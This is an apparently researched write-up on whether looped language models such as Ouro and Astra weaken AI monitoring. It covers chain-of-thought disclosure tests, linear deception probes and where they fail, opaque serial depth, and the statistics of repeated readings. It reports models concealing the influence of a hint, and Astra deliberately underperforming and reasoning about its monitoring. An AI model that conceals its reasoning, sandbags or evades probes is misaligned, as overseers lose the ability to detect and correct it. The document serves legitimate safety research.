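Wang and colleagues used the Thinking versions of Ouro to test whether more iterations make written reasoning less informative. In their most revealing tasks, the prompt presented the correct answer as the user's guess and told the model not to mention what influenced its answer. Another language model, the monitor, read the chain of thought and judged whether it disclosed that the model had relied on the guess. The score is the share of right answers where the monitor found such a disclosure, divided by R, the minimum share of right answers that the guess must have caused, and capped at 100%.

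| Subject of the questions | Four iterations | Eight iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

These scores are for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. Trends on the other five tasks were weaker or different. Changes in accuracy did not explain the declines. Some examples suggest that with more iterations the model treated the guess as an independent check on its work, or left it out.

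The decline on logic questions is large, but the test ran Ouro at only four, six and eight iterations, and Ouro was trained with four. The extra iterations might have given the model more room for unwritten reasoning, or they might have changed how it writes because it was running more iterations than it was trained with. At two iterations, the model repeated itself too often to test. It was also following an instruction to conceal, which is different from concealing something for its own ends. Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor, though differences in training make this comparison noisy.

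A literature search in October 2026 found no demonstration of scheming in a looped model. The closest case is Astra. Financial Express reports that in OpenAI's tests, Astra sometimes deliberately underperformed, reasoned about how it was being monitored, and acted in ways that could undermine the assessment. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only calls to software tools. But OpenAI says these results don't mean Astra routinely deceives users, and Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. None of these findings shows that Astra had a plan to gain power, or that its iterations contained one.

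### Probes for deception

A deception probe doesn't need steps, because it is a linear probe trained on hidden states from deceptive and honest replies. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) build on a design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then feed it the same statement as its reply either way, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The probe learns to predict which instruction the model received. They leave out the last five tokens of the reply, so the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

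The usual score is the area under the curve, the probability that the probe ranks a random deceptive reply above a random honest one. The original probe scored above 0.96 on tests for behaviors such as hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming in evaluations. Natarajan and colleagues tried the same instructions on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and ten sets of deceptive and honest replies.

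| Instructions used to train the probe | Average score on the ten sets |
|---|---|
| The original honest and deceptive pair | 0.689 |
| The pair that did best on separate examples | 0.721 |
| The best pair for each set, chosen from the results | 0.797 |

The original pair scored 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, which is close to guessing. On one set where models lied under pressure about facts they knew, it scored 0.374, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive. The last row of the table is optimistic because the researchers chose the instructions after seeing the results. Probes trained and tested on examples from the same set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The hidden states therefore usually contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies, but a probe trained on one kind of deception often misses another. Natarajan and colleagues also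 cite work showing that such probes wrongly flag fiction and role-play as deceptive.

The search found no deception probe tested on a looped model. Looping doesn't seem to rule one out, since Chen and colleagues' probes could distinguish safe from unsafe answers in Ouro's hidden states. But those probes classified text Ouro had read, which doesn't show that a probe could detect Ouro's own intention to deceive. Anyone building such a probe would also have to choose which iterations to read. In Gemma, the choice among three layers explained only 2.7% of the variation in scores, compared with 70.6% for the instructions, so the choice of iteration might matter less than the training examples.

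How well a probe works may depend on how the deception happens. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their probes respond to the intention to deceive rather than to the content of the reply. If a system reasons that it should hide its goal, it may represent that intention. If it answers from habit, there may be no intention for the probe to find, and a bias spread over a long report may be too weak to detect at any one token. Developers also have no labelled examples of real scheming, so they have to train probes on deception they asked for or provoked.

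### More hidden computation and more readings

Redwood Research uses a measure called opaque serial depth, adapted from Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026). It is similar to effective depth, but measures the length of the longest path through the computation that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as a written token. Looping increases this depth, which is the main reason to think looping makes unwritten scheming more feasible. But Raschka points out that a larger ordinary model may also need to write less.

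Deeper models seem able to complete much longer tasks without writing out their reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that, in open-weight models, 1.3 times as many layers went with a doubling of the time horizon without a chain of thought. This horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. If the relationship held exactly, twice the depth would give a horizon about six times as long. The post warns that these experiments had several confounders and that repeated layers will probably add less than new ones.

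Researchers disagree about how much depth should cause concern. The post describes Fabien Roger's proposal to treat a system as thinking mainly in text unless it performs more than 100,000 operations in a row without passing through readable text. He estimates that GPT-3 performs about 400 in one forward pass, so it could repeat its whole stack 250 times and stay within the limit. Geoffrey Irving replies that specialists in the theory of computation tell him a limit on depth helps only if it is very low. A three-step deception would fit under either limit, so their disagreement matters more for long plans.

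Looping also lets developers change a model's depth after training by changing the number of iterations. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worries that Astra could have a "dial" that is currently set low but would be trivial to turn up. Developers can already run Huginn for more iterations, but the base versions of Ouro got worse when they ran for more iterations than in training.

But looping may make hidden states easier to read. The Jacobian lens can already read some concepts in Ouro and Huginn that a single word can name. For such concepts, Astral Codex Ten is too pessimistic when it describes the thoughts in a loop as lists of numbers that nobody can interpret, so that people would never discover a dangerous one. The post on Astra guesses that a 32-layer model run twice would be slightly easier to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer model, because sharing weights limits what the second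 pass can do. Ouro also rebuilds a concept in each iteration, which could help if it does the same with the concept of a test.

Extra readings are worth less than their number suggests. If n readings have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Averaging four independent readings would halve the error. If the readings have a correlation of 0.9, averaging four reduces it by only 4%, and averaging 32 by 5%. Readings from a settled hidden state would be even more alike. An alarm that goes off whenever any reading crosses a threshold would raise more false alarms as readings are added. If the readings are independent and each has a 1% false alarm rate, four readings would give a false alarm on 3.9% of honest tokens, and 32 readings on 27.5%.

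An iteration that mostly repeats the previous one gives a monitor little new evidence, but it also adds little to the reasoning the model can do without writing it out. Huginn's later iterations are probably like this, because its state settles. An iteration that does new work could provide new evidence, but only if the monitor's tools can read that work.
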